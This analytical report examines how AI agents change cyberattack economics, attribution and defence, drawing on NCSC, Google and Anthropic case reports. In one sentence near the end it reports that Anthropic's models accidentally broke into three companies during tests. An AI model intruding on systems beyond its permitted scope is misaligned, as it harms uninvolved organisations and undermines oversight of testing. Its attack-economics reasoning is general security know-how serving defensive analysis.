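Countries such as China, Russia and the United States already employ people who can break into well-defended networks, so AI adds few new attackers. It mainly lets each expert attack more often. GTG-20006, the Russian-aligned group, had AI agents sort stolen files and rebuild its malware, work that would otherwise have taken up skilled people's time.

AI could also make exploits easier to replace. An agency that has spent months finding a zero-day tends to save it for important targets, because each use gives defenders a chance to discover it. If finding another takes a week, the agency can risk using the first one on a minor official or a supplier's accountant. GTG-10007, which included students, was already using AI to search for new flaws.

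It is hard to tell how much AI helps strong states with their most difficult attacks. The NCSC said in 2025 that only "highly capable state actors" would have the resources to build their own AI models for hacking, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. Attacks using such a model would leave no records with Anthropic or OpenAI, so the public cases may reveal least about the most capable attackers.

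Governments still have to decide which secrets they want and what to do with them. They also still fear retaliation, which limits sabotage far more than spying. If a state could already switch off a rival's power supply but hasn't, the reason is probably fear of what the rival might do in return rather than a lack of hackers. AI is therefore likely to increase spying more than sabotage, at least in peacetime.

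### Weaker states

Smaller or poorer countries could already buy spyware from private companies, but at high prices and on the seller's terms. To build their own hacking agencies, they had to spend years training experts and then keep them from leaving for better-paid jobs. AI eases both problems, because a small team with good agents can do more kinds of work and develop more of its own exploits. Weaker states may gain more than other governments because they could benefit from all three forms of uplift. In 2025, the NCSC assessed it as highly likely that AI tools would enable more states and more groups outside government to break into networks.

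Most of these countries depend on models made elsewhere. An American company can cut them off from a closed model, but nobody can take back an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A weak country that attacks a strong one risks sanctions or a much larger attack in return. It has less to fear from exiles, journalists or an even weaker neighbour, so it may target them first. Anthropic's September cases include surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents, which suggests there is demand for this kind of work.

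The gain for weaker states is still mostly a prediction. The best-documented state cases involve China, Russia and North Korea, which all had large hacking operations before AI. North Korea is poor, but it is very experienced at hacking and already so heavily sanctioned that other countries have few ways left to punish it.

### Organised crime

AI mostly saves gangs time. In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that attack frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but exploit no new weaknesses and give typical attackers no ability they couldn't already get. If that is right, AI increases the number of attacks a gang can carry out more than their sophistication.

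To profit from extra break-ins, a gang has to negotiate with more victims and move more money. Suppose a gang breaks into five companies a month and has enough people to negotiate with eight. If agents raise the number of break-ins to 15, the gang can only negotiate with eight victims, so its income rises by 60% instead of tripling. A model can draft ransom notes, as the 2025 extortionist's did, but somebody still has to move the money without losing it. Even the Binance thieves, who had professional launderers, may have lost a large part of theirs, since the company says it has frozen about 45% of the $6.3 billion.

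AI also does little to reduce criminals' risk of arrest, though many gangs never worried much about it because their members live in countries that won't extradite them.

### Individuals

AI mainly helps individuals by supplying knowledge, so more people can carry out attacks. Among the best evidence for this is RAND's follow-up experiment, in which Claude Code solved the challenges that most volunteers had failed to solve. AI also saves a lone attacker time, because agents can attack several victims at once.

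AI removes more of the obstacles for an individual activist or vandal than for someone who wants money, who still has to collect and launder it without a gang's contacts. Activists and vandals may also do more lasting damage, since an extortionist has a reason to keep the victim's data intact.

Fear of arrest is probably the strongest remaining restraint. Lone attackers often leave plenty of evidence, as the Taiwanese operator did on his exposed server. But the risk of arrest only deters people who expect to be caught, and beginners may not realise how much evidence they leave.

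### Who becomes worth attacking?

For an attacker who wants money, an attack is worth trying when:

*chance of success × gain > cost*

Suppose a gang has a 5% chance of extorting $10,000 from a small dental practice, so an attempt brings in $500 on average. If the attempt takes a skilled person 20 hours at $50 an hour, it costs $1,000, and the gang leaves the practice alone. If an agent does most of the work for $40 and the person spends only an hour on it, the cost falls to $90 and the practice becomes worth attacking.

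The smallest gain that makes an attack worthwhile is its cost divided by its chance of success. In this example, it falls from $20,000 to $1,800. The newly exposed victims are those who would pay something between the two figures, since a bank that might pay millions was always worth attacking. They could include small clinics, schools, charities and family businesses, many of which have nobody responsible for computer security. Even if the agent succeeds only half as often as the person did, the smallest worthwhile gain is $3,600, which still exposes most of them.

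Attackers may also count the risk of prison as a cost. If they value it at $100 per attempt, it adds only a tenth to the cost of the old attack but more than doubles the cost of the new one. The smallest gain that makes the new attack worthwhile then rises from $1,800 to $3,800. Policing could therefore matter more as the other costs fall, if attackers believe the police might catch them.

The same reasoning applies to spies, who want information instead of money. Hacking a junior translator at a ministry might not be worth a month of an expert's time, but it could easily be worth an afternoon of an AI agent's.

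Cheap searching also exposes organisations that were safe mainly because nobody had looked at them. The NCSC warns that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range at a median cost of $168, a price KBY Technologies considers unlikely to stop a motivated attacker. That figure covers only the model, and the network had no security team. But a real attack could cost ten times as much and still be cheaper than hiring a skilled person for a few weeks.

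### An attempt to estimate the total risk

Murray and colleagues tried to quantify these effects in a December 2025 model. The model ranks attackers from amateurs to leading state agencies running their highest-priority operations. It covers nine combinations of attacker and attack, such as a mid-level group using ransomware and a more capable group disrupting infrastructure.

For each combination, the researchers first estimated the yearly damage without AI, using past cases and data on real attacks. They then estimated how the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage would change if attackers had a model with a particular score on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The estimates were ranges, so a computer repeatedly picked a value from each range and multiplied the values to produce a spread of possible damage.

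The estimated damage rose in most cases with the AI of 2025, and significantly further assuming AI could reliably solve every task in both tests. The best models have improved so much since then that the second set of estimates is probably closer to the present. AI appeared to help most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and causing the final damage.

All of this rests on guesses, most of them made by language models in place of experts. One person checked the models' answers for implausible values. Where human experts' answers were available for comparison, the models largely agreed with them about the chance of success, but often gave much lower estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

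The language models were also more certain than the humans, especially about highly capable AI. That is a bad sign, because the humans disagreed most about the hardest tasks. Simulated experts that run on the same underlying model may also share the same mistake, so agreement between them is weak evidence.

Multiplying the four estimates compounds their errors. If each is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are unrelated, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If all four are twice too high, or all four are half what they should be, the result is wrong by a factor of 16. The model is therefore more useful for showing where experts disagree than for predicting damage in dollars.

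### Are attacks getting faster?

Counts of the flaws that attackers exploit provide firmer evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined flaws disclosed and exploited between January 2025 and August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the main figures:

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
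|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 (about 11 a month) | 141 (about 18 a month) |
| Of these, rated high risk | 28 (about 2 a month) | 75 (about 9 a month) |
| Average zero-days exploited | 8 a month | 11 a month |

Attackers were therefore exploiting about seven more flaws a month than in 2025. Three of these seem to be zero-days and the other four patched flaws, if Google counted both in the same way. This fits the company's explanation, quoted in *Google* (Greig, 2026), that the increase came from attackers rapidly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

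In November, however, Google said that attackers had exploited 22 zero-days in August alone, Otto reported. If zero-days appeared independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen less than once in 30 years. But one month is too little to establish a trend, because zero-days often come in groups. An attacker may need several flaws to take over one phone, and an investigator who finds one attacker's tools may discover several exploits at once.

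Google also warned in its review of 2025 that its count of zero-days might change as investigators discovered more past incidents. Some of August's 22 may have been discovered only after the September report, which could explain why the two reports give such different impressions.

The security company CrowdStrike found that attackers now go after 88% of known flaws within two days of their release, according to The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises*. This can't mean that attackers exploit 88% of all disclosed flaws, because Google saw them exploit only about one in 431 of those disclosed in 2026. CrowdStrike may have counted only flaws that somebody eventually attacked, or included failed attempts. It also sells protection against fast attacks, so its figure is best treated as a vendor's claim that attacks have become faster, not as a measure of how many flaws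 attackers use.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two PHP flaws that software makers patched on 21 October show why attempts and successes need separate counts. Most of the hundreds of exploits that appeared within days didn't work, and at first the warnings seemed exaggerated. Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that by 27 October, researchers at the AI company Perplexity had caught an attacker using the flaws successfully. The attacker had broken into a decoy system that Perplexity set up to attract hackers, so that attack harmed no real organisation.

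Hundreds of broken exploits do little harm in themselves, but attackers needed only one that worked, and they soon had it. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes an attack on a European government body in which the attackers reached scrambled passwords and the secret codes behind its second login check. There were signs that they had used AI agents.

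### What besides AI could explain the rise?

The number of newly disclosed flaws more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, so attackers would have had more published flaws to choose from even if they had become no better at hacking. AI may be partly responsible for this increase too, because defenders use it to find flaws. A few companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, accounted for many of the disclosures, so some of the increase may be due to their products or reporting habits.

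Attackers were also getting faster before AI agents were common. The NCSC said in May 2025 that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation had fallen to days. Google says only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on patches than to discover new zero-days. That explanation is plausible, but the counts don't show who used AI.

More exploited flaws don't necessarily mean more attacks either, because a flaw that affects a single embassy counts the same as one that affects 10,000 websites. In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Experts still hadn't seen a corresponding rise in exploitation at the start of November, when NCSC chief executive Richard Horne predicted an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. The agency later found a marked rise in attacks that used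 AI, but some of these may have replaced attacks that the same people would otherwise have carried out by hand.

### Can investigators still tell a state from an amateur?

Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it, because few others had the people or the tools. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of state involvement.

AI can make sophistication a weaker clue that a state was behind an attack. In an invented example, 60% of state operations once looked sophisticated, compared with 2% of amateur ones. Sophistication was then 30 times as common among states, so it was strong evidence of a state attacker. If AI raises the two figures to 80% and 40%, sophistication is only twice as common among states and is weak evidence.

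Anthropic's cases support this. The Changsha group searched for new flaws on a scale that might once have suggested a government agency, but two of its members were undergraduates. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates often didn't understand the systems they had entered, but one of their break-ins, at a software supplier, exposed data from thousands of the supplier's customers.

Anthropic could still say a good deal about who these attackers were. It linked GTG-20006 to Russia through its operator's language, its methods and its interest in Ukrainian officials and military drones. It connected the ShinyHunters affiliates through their shared approach to theft and extortion, and some of them had carelessly exposed their own servers. So investigators have lost one clue but still have others. Anthropic could also read what these attackers had asked Claude to do, which is evidence that investigators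 didn't have before AI. It would have much less evidence about an attacker who ran an open-weight model.

Some of the remaining clues may weaken too. Investigators often recognise a group by its tools, but Martin reported an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored hackers were using ARTEX. If everyone downloads the same framework, finding it on a server does little to identify who put it there. AI can also write fluent messages in a language the attacker doesn't speak. The choice of victims is harder to disguise, because a spy who wants a particular ministry's secrets has to attack that ministry.

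Governments can't retaliate against an attacker they can't identify, so a state has less reason to hold back if it believes that others will mistake its work for a criminal's. The opposite mistake is also dangerous, since a government could punish a rival state for an attack that a student carried out.

### Why AI is harder to use for defence

Defenders have the same models and often better access to them, but can't use them as freely. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, points out that an attacker gets a clear signal when something works. A defender who changes a setting may never know whether it prevented an attack. Automated systems do best when they can tell success from failure, so this difference favours attackers.

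Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose exploit fails usually loses a few minutes, while a faulty patch can cut off a company's staff from its network. Chismon says a person must therefore weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. He advises organisations to begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports on new threats, and considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on. The NCSC is building its own system, Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

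For now, automated attacks are easier to notice, which helps defenders. CrowdStrike found that AI agents set off 2.5 times as many security alerts as people did. The NCSC also says that attack frameworks are easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be harder to detect.

A noisy attack is easier to detect only if someone is monitoring for it. When Anthropic's models accidentally broke into three companies during tests, none of the companies noticed. Cheap attacks now also threaten small organisations, which are probably even less likely to notice a break-in because few can afford a security team.

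### The NCSC's advice

After AISI published its Zero Energy results in December 2026, the NCSC told organisations to reconsider their risks and treat any assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. KBY Technologies summarises its main recommendations:

- Disconnect from the internet anything that doesn't need to be there, and put many of the remaining systems behind a secure login or private network.
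- Know what is still exposed, watch it continuously and install patches "within hours (rather than days)".
- Replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Until then, assume that someone may already have broken into them.
- Use passkeys, which replace passwords with a login tied to the user's device, or a second login check where passkeys aren't available.
- Keep backups, test them and practise responding to an attack.

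Starting with disconnection makes sense because an attacker can't directly reach a system that isn't on the internet, however good their AI is. Patching protects an organisation only if it fixes each flaw before an attacker exploits it, and not every organisation can patch that quickly. A hospital may need to test a patch for days before trusting it on a machine that treats patients, and a small charity may have nobody to install one outside working hours.

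The NCSC acknowledges that none of these precautions is new, but says they would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. That is reassuring, but many organisations have had the same advice for years without following it.

### Will defenders win in the long run?

There is a good argument that they will, because developers can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers look for them. This has already begun. Martin reported that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in one month.

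Finding a flaw can also help attackers, at least for a while. In early 2026, an AI agent from the security firm Hacktron discovered a serious flaw in software that companies use for remote access. Within four days of its disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more were doing so within a week. Google found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI would let an attacker run their own code on the victim's system, compared with 26% of other flaws. The company thinks this is largely because researchers point AI at the most sensitive software. That is sensible, but it also means attackers can learn about some of the most useful flaws from the resulting patches.

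Whether this leaves an organisation safer depends on how quickly it installs patches. Suppose attackers begin exploiting a flaw two days after its disclosure, and a company takes the traditional 30 days to install the fix, so it is exposed for 28 days. Ten such flaws a year, without overlapping, would expose it for 280 days. If AI doubles the number of flaws, the company could be exposed all year. A company that installs every fix on the first day would avoid these attacks and benefit from the better software.

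The long-run argument is therefore strongest for products that largely update themselves, such as web browsers and phones, and weakest for old equipment whose maker has stopped issuing fixes or gone out of business, because AI can find new flaws in it that nobody will repair. Horne expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. Many organisations that depend on such equipment, including hospitals and water companies, will struggle to replace it by then.
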